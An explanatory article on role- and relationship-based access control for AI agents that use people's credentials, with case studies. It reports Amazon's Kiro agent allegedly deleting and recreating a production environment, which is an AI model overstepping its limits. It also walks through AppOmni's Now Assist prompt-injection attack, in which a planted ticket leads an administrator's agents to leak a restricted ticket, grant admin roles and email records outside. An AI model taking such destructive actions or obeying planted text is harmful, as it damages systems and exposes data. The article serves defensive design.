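# Role-based and relationship-based access control for AI agents that use a person's credentials

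## How systems decide who may act, and what changes when an agent logs in as a person

Access control is the branch of computer security that determines who may do what to which resource, such as who may read a file, restart a server or approve a payment. For most of its history, "who" meant a person at a keyboard or a program that an administrator had set up for a fixed job. An AI agent fits neither description well. It is a program built around a large language model (LLM) that takes a goal in ordinary language, picks its own steps and carries them out through tools such as a command line, a database connection or a web browser. It often gets access by using a person's key, token or open browser session, and the systems it reaches then treat it as that person.

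When an agent logs in as a person, it raises questions of permission (what may the agent do?), attribution (how can anyone later establish that the agent, and not the person, acted?) and notice (how can a system's owner tell an agent that it is unwelcome?). All three depend on how the system decides what to allow after a login.

### From login to decision

Dana, a payroll clerk, wants to read a file in her company's payroll folder, which is on a server she reaches over SSH (Secure Shell, a standard protocol for logging in to remote machines). Her client needs a credential, which is anything that proves an identity to the system, such as a password, a session cookie, an access token or, in this case, a private key. *The Secure Shell (SSH) Authentication Protocol* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) specifies the steps. The client uses the private key to sign data that includes the session identifier,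 Dana's user name and the matching public key. The server checks that the key is valid for Dana and that the signature is correct. If both checks succeed, the server must accept the request, though it may ask for further proof. Under the specification, "the possession of a private key serves as authentication". The signed data has no field for who or what started the client.

The server now has a principal, meaning an entity that an access control system can name, grant permissions to and record. Principals are usually people, but Lampson notes in *Computer Security in the Real World* that they may also be groups, machines or programs. His model places a guard between the principal and the object, here the payroll file. The guard allows or stops each request based on information about who the principal is and who may do what to the object. Many current designs split the guard into a component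 that intercepts the request and a policy engine that decides whether this principal may perform this action on this object. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, recommends this split for agents because it gives security staff one place to manage policy.

Lampson separates three jobs. Authentication establishes who is making the request. Authorization determines who may perform which operations on the object. Audit records the guard's decisions so that someone can later work out what happened and why. A system can do one job well and another badly. For example, the signature check on Dana's key may be flawless while the authorization rule lets every employee read the salaries. Lampson also observes that people notice too little access at once, because they cannot get their work done, but too much access goes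 unnoticed until an audit or an obvious attack. An agent that uses Dana's login gets any excess access she has accumulated over the years, including access she has forgotten about and would never use.

### Two ways to write the rule

In role-based access control (RBAC), permissions attach to roles, and people get those permissions when an administrator assigns them a role. For example, a company might create a role for payroll clerks, give it permission to read the payroll folder, and assign it to a clerk named Dana. When Dana moves to marketing, the administrator removes the role and she loses the permission, without anyone having to edit the folder's settings.

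Relationship-based access control (ReBAC) grants permission when a chain of recorded relationships connects the principal to the object. The company records that Dana belongs to the payroll team, that the payroll team may view the payroll folder, and that the March file is in that folder. The policy engine can follow these relationships from Dana to the file, so it allows Dana to view it. Moving the file to another folder can change whether Dana may view it, even if Dana's own record stays the same.

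Both models start from the principal that the login produced. If an agent logs in with Dana's key, the engine looks up Dana's roles or relationships and returns the same decision it would for Dana. That decision is correct for Dana, but the useful decision would be about the agent, or about the agent and Dana together.

### What the agent adds

A valid key has never proved that Dana typed the command herself, since she might have run a script or a thief might have copied the key. But an ordinary script does what its author wrote. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) contrasts conventional distributed systems, where code fixes the sequence of calls in advance, with agent workflows, where the sequence is composed during the run from text that mixes instructions with outside material. The user specifies a goal, and the agent selects the operations and may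 change its plan when it finds something new.

Suppose Dana tells her agent to find out why a colleague's March pay came out short. The agent could open that colleague's record, read the whole folder to compare, or upload the folder to a hosted analysis service, which would give salary data to another company. Any of these routes might produce the right answer, but Dana chose none of them. Zhou and Zhang write that finishing the task does not establish that the agent stayed within the authority the user delegated, and that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. They also distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. A permission covers a specific operation. A grant passes part of the user's authority to the agent for a task, under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation, by the user or a reviewer, of a sensitive step. Dana's private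 key opens everything she can open but encodes no grant or approval.

South argues that the change lies in how people give instructions. South treats clicking a button as a clear and auditable grant of intent, whereas an agent given a forwarded email thread with a line of instruction must work out what the person wanted and how far its authority extends. This somewhat overstates how clearly a click shows intent, since South concedes, in discussing "consent fatigue", that people who face a stream of approval prompts start to approve them by reflex. But even a careless click ties a person to one particular operation, unlike a stated goal.

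Systems could once infer from a valid credential that a person had chosen the action, because the same person usually filled several roles. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists the parties that may now be distinct: the actor that chooses the action, the user who requested the task, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request. When Dana opens the file herself, she requests the task, chooses the action and holds the key, but when her agent opens it, the signature shows only that the agent was able to use her key.

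### Impersonation, delegation and an identity of its own

The three ways an agent can hold authority differ in which identities reach the server. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, gives the standard definitions of the first two. OAuth is a widely used set of standards for how an application obtains a token and presents it to a service.

When an agent impersonates a person, the server receives only the person's identity. Jones and colleagues write that the impersonating party gets all the rights of the party it impersonates "within some defined rights context" and is indistinguishable from that party in that context. The context can be narrow, because the issuer can limit an impersonation token to certain operations, to ten minutes or to a single use. An agent that uses Dana's SSH key has no such limit unless somebody has put one on the key.

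Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and acts under authority a person has given it. The server can identify the payroll assistant as the requester and Dana as the person it represents. Dana may have delegated only some of her rights. A policy engine that receives both identities can also require both to have the permission, a rule called permission intersection.

The remaining case is an agent that has its own identity and isn't acting for a person, such as a nightly job that checks payroll totals. Jones and colleagues mention this case but exclude it, because a principal acting on its own behalf is neither impersonating nor representing anyone. An administrator grants such an agent its permissions directly.

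| Arrangement | What the agent presents | Whom the server can name | What the log can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Dana's key, her session or a token in her name | Dana | Dana read the March file |
| Delegation | A credential that identifies both parties | The payroll assistant and Dana | The payroll assistant read the March file for Dana |
| Own identity | The agent's own credential | The payroll assistant | The payroll assistant read the March file |

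The log entries show what each arrangement makes it possible to record, but a service may record less. A token may identify both Dana and the agent, but if the receiving service reads only Dana's name, its record looks just like impersonation. Jones and colleagues allow that some parts of an identity system may have information about an impersonation that the receiving service lacks, so an investigator might recover the agent's part from the token issuer's records. When the agent has its own identity, the log shows which program acted but not who answers for it. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a human principal, which in this case requires another source, such as a register of who deployed the agent.

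Impersonation is common. According to South, services often log an agent's call on a user's behalf in the same way as the user's own action. Agents that operate a web browser are even harder to identify because they use the same pages as the person and bypass the controls that protect APIs. South considers it nearly impossible to tell their actions from the user's.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treated much of this as open in February 2026. In the draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project that would let access management systems distinguish agent identities from human ones and link each agent to specific users. They ask the public how to handle delegation "on behalf of" someone, how to tie an agent's actions back to a human authorization, and how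 to set least privilege (the smallest set of permissions that a task needs) when nobody can fully predict at deployment what the agent will do. The project concentrates on the easier case, agents inside an enterprise, and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work.

### The confused deputy

A separate identity does not solve every problem of borrowed authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) is the classic demonstration. It tells a story, which Hardy describes as nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

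Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory that also held the company's billing records. The compiler collected statistics on how people used the programming language, and staff had given it permission to write files in that directory so that it could save these statistics. Users ran the compiler on their own programs and could name a file to receive debugging output. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

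Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its licence and the user who invoked it, but could not specify which to use for a given file. He says checking file names would not have fixed this, because some users might have a legitimate reason to send output to that directory. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications turned out to need more than two. Hardy prefers to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorize the holder to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, and the user had none. A confused deputy is a program that has been led to use its own authority, or its user's, on behalf of a party that lacks that authority.

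Surapani and colleagues put prompt injection in the same category. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that an agent will read, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. For example, an invoice in Dana's folder might contain a request to email the salary list to an outside address. If the agent complies, both permission checks pass because Dana is allowed to read the list and to send email, even though the attacker has no credentials.

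Delegation offers limited protection here. Tymshare's operating system identified the compiler correctly and still let it destroy the file. If the payroll assistant had its own identity, the company could give it fewer permissions for an attacker to exploit, and the log would identify it as the source of its actions. The assistant could still misuse the permissions it has.

### Telling an agent to stay out

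A permission check either allows or denies a request. Sometimes an owner wants to tell automated clients something more specific, for example that a server is in production and that agents should leave it alone. To do this, the resource can send text addressed to these clients over the same channel as its ordinary output, which is called an in-band notice.

The login banner is the closest familiar comparison. SSH lets a server send text before authentication succeeds, and Ylonen and Lonvick explain that such warnings may matter for legal protection in some jurisdictions. Login banners are written for people. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* reproduces a US federal control that requires a banner to tell users, among other things, that they are accessing a government system and that unauthorized use can bring penalties. The banner must stay on the screen until users acknowledge it. The guidance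 in Tenable's *System Use Notification* limits these notices to logon interfaces with human users.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) adapts the login banner for AI agents. The sample banner opens with a directive ("deny") and a reason, on a line in a fixed format that software can search for. A plain-English notice then identifies the machine as a production system that prohibits automated and LLM-agent access, and includes the instruction "If you are an AI agent, recuse yourself". The agent is supposed to disconnect and report the notice to its operator. The banner doesn't change the login procedure, so a client with valid credentials can ignore it and still log in. Munirathinam states that the banner is a request, not a security boundary. An agent that runs a single command without an interactive session may not see the banner at all, because its client may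 never display it.

The server in this example sends its notice to everyone, including Dana, because it cannot tell which readers are agents, and it relies on each reader to recognize whether the notice applies to it. Munirathinam starts from this problem that a server cannot distinguish an agent from the human whose key the agent holds. The problem also undermines permission and attribution. If a company wants to keep agents out of the payroll folder but receives only Dana's name, it has no separate principal to write a rule for. It can either remove Dana's own access or leave the agent's in place, and its log will attribute the agent's reading to her.

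An owner could use timing, request rate or command patterns to guess which sessions are automated, though Munirathinam classes such methods as heuristic and defeatable. If the agent had a reliable separate identity, the policy engine could refuse it and still admit Dana, and the notice would only need to explain the refusal.

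## An agent with an engineer's role: the AWS Kiro outage

In December 2025, a service that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, use to track their spending broke down in one region. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (2026) traced the outage to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, which was working with an engineer's permissions. Amazon replied that a misconfigured role, not AI, was the cause. Testing that reply requires a more exact account of roles than the payroll example gave, particularly of sessions, which determine what permissions an agent gets when it runs under someone else's login.

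### Users, roles and sessions

Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues set out the usual formal model of RBAC in *Role-Based Access Control Models* (1996). A group working with NIST proposed a standard based on that model in 2001, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) adopted the standard in 2004. The examples below are about Marek, an engineer at Dana's company who looks after the dashboard managers use to track the company's cloud spending.

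| Part of the model | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Users (U) | The people who can hold roles | Marek |
| Roles (R) | Named job functions | Operator, environment administrator |
| Permissions (P) | Approvals to perform an operation on an object | Delete the production environment |
| User-role assignment (UA) | A set of user-role pairs, UA ⊆ U × R | (Marek, operator) |
| Role-permission assignment (PA) | A set of permission-role pairs, PA ⊆ P × R | (restart the dashboard, operator) |
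| Sessions (S) | Each session belongs to one user and activates a subset of that user's roles | Marek's terminal this morning, with only the operator role active |

The permissions available in a session *s* are the union of those attached to its active roles:

permissions(*s*) = { *p* : (*p*, *r*) ∈ PA for some role *r* active in *s* }

Each session belongs to one user, who can switch roles on and off during it or run several sessions at once with different roles active. Sandhu and colleagues valued this as a way to practise least privilege. Someone who holds a powerful role can leave it off until a job requires it.

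The full model adds a role hierarchy and constraints. In a hierarchy, a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. If the company ranks environment administrator above operator, Marek automatically gets the operator's permissions when he activates the administrator role.

The best-known constraint is separation of duty, which keeps one person from completing a sensitive process alone. A static rule prevents anyone from being assigned both the role for submitting production changes and the role for approving them. A dynamic rule lets one person hold both roles but not activate them in the same session. Under the dynamic rule, Marek could still submit a change in one session, log out, and approve it in the next. A company that wants two people to look at every change must also check that the author and approver of each change are different people.

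### Forty permissions for a job that needs three

Marek holds three roles. The developer role carries 24 permissions, the operator role 14 and the environment administrator role 8. Six permissions each appear in two of the roles, so a session with all three active has 24 + 14 + 8 − 6 = 40 distinct permissions. The dashboard shows last week's figures because a setting has the wrong value. Fixing it requires three permissions: to read the dashboard's logs, to read its configuration and to change that setting. Marek tells a coding agent to fix the dashboard, and it runs in his terminal, inside his session.

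The agent gets all 40 permissions. It has no entry in UA, so the policy engine works out what it may do from the roles active in Marek's session, and the definition has no way to lend only part of them. The 37 permissions that the repair doesn't need include deleting the production environment and creating a new one. An agent might do that as a repair, since a new environment would start with the correct setting. An attacker who gets the agent to read an instruction can also use all 37.

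Suppose instead that the company creates a dashboard repair role with only the three permissions the repair needs, and Marek opens a session with only that role active. The same agent now has just those three permissions. If it tries to delete the environment, the engine denies the request. Marek has to leave his other three roles off, because permissions add up across active roles. With all four active, the agent would still have 40 permissions.

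The model lets users change their active roles at will, and this gap in the protection matters more for agents than it did for people. If Marek can activate the administrator role with one command and no further proof, so can an agent running in his terminal, because the engine treats its commands as his. The narrow session would then prevent accidents but would not stop an agent that decided it needed more access. Activation has to require something the agent lacks, such as a touch of Marek's hardware key or a colleague's approval.

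The company could also make the agent a separate user. Sandhu and colleagues defined a user as a human being, noting that the concept could be extended to intelligent autonomous agents but leaving them out for simplicity. If UA assigns the agent only the dashboard repair role, the agent can never have more than three permissions, even if it activates everything it holds.

As with Dana's key, only Marek's name appears in the session log. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes a way to tell an engineer and an agent apart on AWS. Coding agents leave identifying details in the environment of the programs they launch (Claude Code, for instance, sets a session ID there). A company's login service can add those details to the token it issues, and they are then recorded in CloudTrail, AWS's audit log. This record depends on the agent's cooperation, and Steele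 relies on agents generally not trying to hide.

### What happened in December

The interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer and lasted 13 hours. Four unnamed people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes in mid-December, and that the agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

An Amazon spokesperson confirmed the interruption to Reuters on 20 February 2026, the day after the newspaper's report. In its published reply, Amazon called the event brief, without giving a duration, and said it affected one of AWS's 39 geographic Regions. The company said that computing, storage and databases were unaffected and that no customer had inquired about the interruption. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted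 a production environment. The claim that it did therefore rests on the newspaper's four unnamed sources, and Amazon's postmortem was an internal document.

On permissions the two accounts are closer than their tone suggests. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and in its own reply Amazon wrote of a "misconfigured role". Neither account lists the permissions. (On AWS, a role is technically an identity that a person or program takes on for a session, with temporary credentials. Taking it on corresponds roughly to activating a role in the formal model, and whatever runs in the session gets what the role allows.)

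According to the Financial Times, a second person would normally have had to approve the changes, but the engineers involved did not require this. Amazon afterwards introduced staff training and what it calls "mandatory peer review for production access". The change probably turned a second person's approval from a practice engineers could skip into a condition of access.

Engineers elsewhere skip reviews too. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it. The survey comes from SonarSource, which sells code-checking software and so has an interest in the finding.

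Amazon told the Financial Times that by default Kiro "requests authorisation before taking any action". Neither the newspaper nor Amazon says whether the engineer had turned these requests off or had approved the deletion when Kiro asked. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that the requests were off, though the remark covered two outages. Either way, the requests go to the person running the agent, so they could not have ensured that a second person reviewed the deletion.

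The other, earlier outage reportedly involved Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Yet the Financial Times quotes the company as attributing "both instances" to user error and adding that the second did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Perhaps Amazon means that something did go wrong, but where customers could not see it. Too little is public about that event to learn much from it.

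### The role or the agent?

Amazon argues that the same issue could occur with any developer tool or with a manual action. This is correct as a statement about permissions. A permission in RBAC pairs an operation with an object, and the engine's decision doesn't depend on who or what chose the operation. If the role had not included permission to delete the environment, the engine would have blocked the deletion whether the request came from Kiro, a script or the engineer. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, similarly told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, "AI or not", without peer review.

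"User error" is a less convincing description. Administrators decide which permissions a role carries (PA) and who holds it (UA). If the role carried too many permissions, the mistake was in PA, and if the engineer held a role meant for someone else, it was in UA. Amazon's phrase "misconfigured role" points to PA. Either way, whoever administered the roles made the mistake, and that may not have been the engineer using Kiro. The engineer may have made a different mistake by letting Kiro work on production without a second approval.

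A misconfigured role also explains only why the deletion was possible. According to the newspaper, Kiro chose to delete the environment. The "not AI" claim is right in the stronger sense only if an engineer with the same surplus permissions and the same fault to fix would have been about as likely to delete it. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the newspaper's report contains no figures, and a single incident can't establish a rate. There is some reason to expect such mistakes to be more common with agents. People can hold surplus permissions for years without using them, partly because they know what a production environment is for and what deleting it would do. An agent that considers every permitted route to its goal may use them.

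Even if the role had been configured exactly as Amazon intended, it could well have included permission to delete the environment, since an engineer who runs an environment may occasionally need to delete it. An agent in the engineer's session would then have had that permission too, and correcting the role would not have prevented the outage. Peer review would have helped, because a reviewer examines the proposed action as well as the permission to perform it. Amazon's adoption of peer review is not an admission that AI was at fault, since reviewers also catch human mistakes. But peer review guards against bad decisions, which Amazon's diagnosis does not mention because it covers only permissions.

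In March 2026 Amazon disputed reports about an unrelated set of outages on its shopping site. It said that only one of them had involved AI tools, and that in that case a team of engineers had made a user error, which the company's own systems had let spread further than it should have. That explanation, which separates the error from the system that let it spread, would have suited the Kiro incident better than "user error" alone.

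### A role for the agent

AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* recommends nearly the opposite of what Amazon's employees described. AWS warns that an agent which assumes a user's role has all of the user's permissions for the whole session and leaves an audit trail that merges the agent's actions with the user's. It advises giving each agent a dedicated role and suggests organization-wide policies that help prevent agents from assuming human roles. When an agent works for a person, AWS recommends that a token carry the person's identity as signed information, so that the services the agent reaches can apply that person's permissions without the agent holding the person's credentials. The guidance is for customers who build agents, and AWS does not present it as an account of how Amazon's own engineers work.

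Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, wrote in November 2026 that an agent working for an employee should at most inherit that employee's permissions, and that he expected many jobs to call for fewer, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). The upper limit alone would have permitted everything Kiro is said to have done, and Marek's agent stays within it even with all 40 permissions. Giving an agent fewer permissions than the employee has would make a difference, but somebody has to decide how far to reduce them.

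Someone still has to make that decision when an agent has its own identity. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that AWS used its annual conference in December 2026 to announce IAM for Agents, a service that gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. (IAM, short for identity and access management, is the AWS system that holds roles and policies.) KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) objects that an agent under a broad role can still do everything that role allows, whatever its identity is called. The formal model supports this objection, since adding a user to U doesn't change the permissions that PA gives each role.

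Separate identities can even weaken separation of duty. If Marek's company requires a second user to approve each production change, he can't approve changes the agent makes in his session, because they count as his. But if the agent is a separate user, Marek can approve its changes, and the system counts two users although only one person has reviewed them. To prevent this, the company would have to record whom each agent works for and require approval from someone else. Microsoft's security guidance recommends that every agent have a named owner, which would supply part of that record.

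### Roles for tasks, and for a limited time

Microsoft advises companies to design roles around discrete tasks, such as drafting a ticket or summarizing labelled documents, and not around teams or organization charts. It describes how agents end up with too much access. A team gives an agent a broad Reader role because the first job seems to involve only reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so it grants more write access than the fixes require. Microsoft recommends separate roles for reading and writing, and an extra approval for deletions, exports and privilege changes.

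How much this slows people down depends on how often agents write. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that one of the Kiro teams uses to diagnose production alarms. Reads make up 96.9% of its tool calls, and Somarouthu notes that the team can gate the rest. In a run of 1,000 calls, about 31 might need a person's attention. This figure comes from one team's diagnostic work, and an agent that deploys software would presumably write more. The figure also doesn't measure harm. A single deletion among the 31 could take a service down, and some reads do damage too, as in the example of Dana's payroll folder.

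Time limits reduce the exposure further. Under just-in-time activation, the agent normally has a minimal role and receives a stronger one only while a workflow needs it. If Marek's agent needs write access for half an hour twice a week, it holds that access for one hour of a 40-hour week. During that hour, it can still do everything the role allows, and it can issue a deletion command in seconds. In the December incident, even if the engineer had obtained a broad role for only thirty minutes, with a colleague's consent, Kiro could still have deleted the environment.

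Someone who approves an activation sees only which role the agent requests, not what it will do with that role. Microsoft also lists approval of individual actions as an option, which would have required a person to review the deletion itself. It would also mean more prompts, and so more of the consent fatigue that South describes.

Narrow roles can also be risky in combination. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks low-risk, but the agent can combine them to do things that nobody authorized as a whole. A dynamic separation-of-duty rule could forbid the agent to activate two of these roles together, but only if one policy engine controls both, and often none does. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that large companies will run agents across different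 clouds and applications, and that she doesn't think the industry has fully solved how to govern them as one environment.

### Ceilings on what a role can allow

A permission ceiling guards against the mistake Amazon described. AWS calls its version a permission boundary and reserves its higher ratings for customers who put one on every agent role. An agent can perform an action only if both the boundary and the policy attached to its role allow it.

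Suppose Marek's company limits all agent roles to five permissions, which cover reading logs and configuration and changing a few settings. If an administrator later attaches all 40 of Marek's permissions to the agent's role by mistake, the agent still has no more than five. It could delete the environment only if someone had misconfigured the boundary as well. (Permission intersection works in a similar way, with the person's own permissions as the ceiling.)

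Ceilings on an agent's permissions help only as long as people leave them in place. AWS describes teams that expand an agent's permissions whenever it gets an access-denied error, without asking whether the agent should have made the request. No single expansion looks alarming, but the agent's role gradually approaches the broad access that the company had set out to avoid.

### The objection that roles multiply

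Narrow roles multiply quickly, a problem administrators call role explosion. Twelve tasks in three environments and five regions make 12 × 3 × 5 = 180 possible roles. If each of 20 agents needs its own set, the total reaches 3,600. A role hierarchy can add more, because Sandhu and colleagues create private roles for permissions that senior roles should not inherit.

Agents are already making identities and permissions harder to track. ITPro cites a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organization, in which 76% of organizations reported sharp growth in non-human identities. AWS notes that agents' permissions can drift much faster than annual reviews can follow, so reviewers can't tell a permission the agent no longer uses from one it will soon need.

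The objection is about security as much as convenience. According to Microsoft, the fastest way to create long-term risk is to grant a broad Owner or Admin role to get a pilot project moving and never revisit it. Administrators who maintain 180 roles will be more tempted to do this than administrators who maintain 15. A company that designs many narrow roles could therefore end up granting broader access than if it had designed fewer and maintained them.

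Defenders of task-based roles can answer that the number of roles should depend on the number of tasks, not agents. Twenty agents that do the same repair can share one role. Sharing a role used to make it harder to tell which agent had acted, but Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* reports a preview in which AWS distinguishes agents that share a role. AWS bases each agent's identity on evidence from the service that runs it, and customers can use that identity in access policies and in CloudTrail. The preview supports agents on two AWS services, so it would not identify an agent on an engineer's laptop.

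Policy conditions can account for environments and regions. AWS recommends policies that restrict access by region, resource tag, time window and source network. With such conditions, Marek's company could use 12 roles instead of the 180 it would otherwise need.

That is a good way to reduce the number of rules the company has to maintain, but each rule will be harder to understand. Once access can depend on a tag or a time window, a reviewer has to read the conditions as well as the roles to know what an agent may do. The company has moved partway to attribute-based access control, in which the engine evaluates properties of the user, the object and the circumstances.

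Task-based roles also require someone to know the tasks in advance. An administrator can list the three permissions needed to "change this setting", but nobody can list those needed to "find out why the dashboard is wrong and fix it" until someone has found the cause. People often give agents instructions of the second kind. A workable compromise is to let the agent investigate with a read-only role, propose a specific change, and receive write access for that change alone. Under this arrangement, an agent would have had to propose deleting and recreating Cost Explorer's environment before it could do so, preferably to someone other than the engineer who assigned it the task.

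## One assistant for many users: the ServiceNow Now Assist case

Marek's agent worked for one engineer, but a help-desk assistant serves a whole company. It therefore runs with the roles of whichever employee starts it, and it reads text that other employees wrote. In November 2025 AppOmni, which sells security products for business software, reported that someone with few permissions could exploit this in Now Assist, the AI assistant on ServiceNow's platform. Companies use the platform to handle support tickets and other internal requests.

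Aaron Costello, who led AppOmni's security research, staged the attack on agents he had deployed, so the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, lists it as risk research, not an incident.

### How a ticket's author borrowed an administrator's role

A Now Assist agent that can't finish a task alone can hand part of it to another agent. A component called the Orchestrator looks for a suitable one among discoverable agents on the same team. According to AppOmni, agents published to the same chat channel join one team and become discoverable by default, often without anyone realizing it.

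Costello used two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One reads and summarizes support tickets so that staff can categorize them. The other can read, create and update many kinds of records, including tickets. He made both available only to an administrator. He then created a user who could open new tickets but could not read anyone else's. As that user, he wrote a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent that read it.

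| Step | Whose role applies | Why the system allows it |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes the ticket | The user's | The user may create tickets |
| The administrator asks the categorizing agent to process it | The administrator's | The administrator may use the agent and read the ticket |
| The categorizing agent hands work to the record agent | The administrator's | Both agents are discoverable and on one team |
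| The record agent reads a restricted ticket | The administrator's | The administrator may read it |
| The record agent copies the contents into the user's ticket | The administrator's | The administrator may update tickets |
| The user opens the ticket | The user's | Users may read their own tickets |

None of these steps breaks a rule, yet the user reads a ticket that the access rules bar them from seeing. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during all of these tests.

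The attack depends on whose role the agents use. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* (2025) describes a default setting called "dynamic user", under which an agent runs as the logged-in user who invoked it. ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* (2025) calls this impersonation. The default stops people from using an agent to exceed their own permissions. If the low-privileged user had started the agents, they would have run with that user's role and failed to read the restricted ticket. But the default does not protect the administrator against instructions in other people's tickets.

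### The correct answer to the wrong question

In the formal RBAC model, a session's permissions depend only on its active roles. The session here belonged to the administrator, who was allowed to read the restricted ticket and update the other one, so the role checks were correct. But the company needed to know whether the planted ticket's author was entitled to have the restricted ticket read and copied, and the decision never took the author's identity into account.

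Hardy's compiler misused its own permission, whereas the Now Assist agents had only the administrator's authority, and the misleading text came from a third person who took no part in the session. (An agent that holds delegations from several people must also choose whose authority to use.) Because an agent inherits its user's role, the danger of a planted ticket depends on who processes it. A junior colleague's agent might be unable to follow the instructions, while an administrator's agent could follow them in full. The person who planted the ticket therefore only has to wait until someone with sufficient access opens the queue.

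ServiceNow's access control lists (ACLs) for agents do not close this gap. They determine who may start an agent, and ServiceNow's documentation says that they don't determine what it can access afterwards. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* (2026) sets out the full order of checks, which alternates between ACLs and role masks for the workflow, the agent and the tool. A role mask is a list of roles that an agent may inherit. The roles that remain are those that appear in the user's own set and in every mask along the way:

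effective roles = user's roles ∩ workflow mask ∩ agent mask

Suppose the administrator holds three roles, for managing users, editing tickets and viewing payroll, and the mask for both agents contains only ticket editing. The agents can no longer make anyone an administrator, which rules out the worst of Costello's results. They can still copy the restricted ticket, because the remaining role lets them read and update tickets. A stricter mask on the categorizing agent might prevent this if the restriction carried over when that agent recruited another one. ServiceNow's published order covers a workflow that calls an agent and an agent that uses a tool, but it doesn't explicitly cover a handover between two agents on a team.

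ServiceNow also lets a company run an agent as an "AI user", a separate account with fixed roles. Narrow roles would limit the harm even when an administrator starts the agent. However, ServiceNow presents the option mainly as a way to give an agent higher privileges than the person who invokes it. A low-privileged user could then mislead the agent, much as the compiler was misled, without waiting for an administrator to start it.

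The records have a similar gap. ServiceNow says that users can see transactions recorded under the name of the agent that performed them, and that administrators can see which agent's action somebody approved. This is better than a log with only the administrator's name. But an investigator who knows which agent copied the ticket, and for whom, still has to find out which text prompted it. Once they know which ticket to look at, they can identify the attacker from its recorded owner.

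### Intended behaviour and unsafe defaults

ServiceNow's security staff told Costello that the behaviour was intended. According to The Hacker News (2025), the company maintained that the system worked as designed and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. CyberScoop reports that ServiceNow did patch a separate vulnerability in the same family of agents, which was also discovered as a result of AppOmni's research. Treating the two differently is reasonable up to a point, because customers can change every setting that Costello's attack relied on, while only ServiceNow could repair faulty code.

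Costello told The Hacker News that the discovery was alarming because it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" rather than a bug, and that these settings are easy to overlook. AppOmni adds that most users, and even platform administrators, don't know about the components that connect agents. The disagreement is therefore about whether customers should have to find and change the settings themselves.

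AppOmni has the stronger argument. Each setting may be intended, but a company that accepts the defaults gets shared teams, discoverable agents and inherited roles together. Hardly any customer intends the result, which is that a person who can't read a ticket can get an administrator's agent to deliver it. AppOmni has a commercial interest here, since it launched a monitoring product for these agents in November 2025 and recommends it in the report. However, ServiceNow's documentation confirms the inherited roles, and ServiceNow did not dispute the behaviour.

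ServiceNow has since tightened some settings. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* (2026) says that on newly activated systems nobody can use an agent until an administrator writes an ACL for it, while existing customers have to opt in. That change would not have stopped Costello's attack, because the administrator was allowed to start the agents. Role masking is more relevant. ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* (2026) recommends keeping it on because agents otherwise inherit every role of the user who invokes them, a risk ServiceNow rates as medium. As of September 2026, dynamic user was still the default identity.

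AppOmni also recommends supervised mode, in which a person must approve each use of a powerful tool. It says that attacks of this kind succeed only when tools run without supervision, but that may be too confident. The administrator would see a request to update the same ticket they had asked the agent to process, and would have to notice that the new text came from somewhere else. Someone working through a long queue could easily miss that and approve the request.

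### Limiting which agents can call one another

AppOmni recommends splitting agents into teams, each limited to one job. In a single team of ten discoverable agents, each can call nine others, which makes 90 possible handovers. Five teams of two allow only ten. If the categorizing agent and the record agent were on different teams, the planted text could still distort the summary of its own ticket, but the categorizing agent could not recruit the record agent to do the copying.

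A planted instruction can cause an action only if the team has the tools for it and whoever started the session has permission for it. Smaller teams reduce the available tools, and role masks reduce the permissions. Administrators can check either restriction before an attack, without predicting what an attacker will write.

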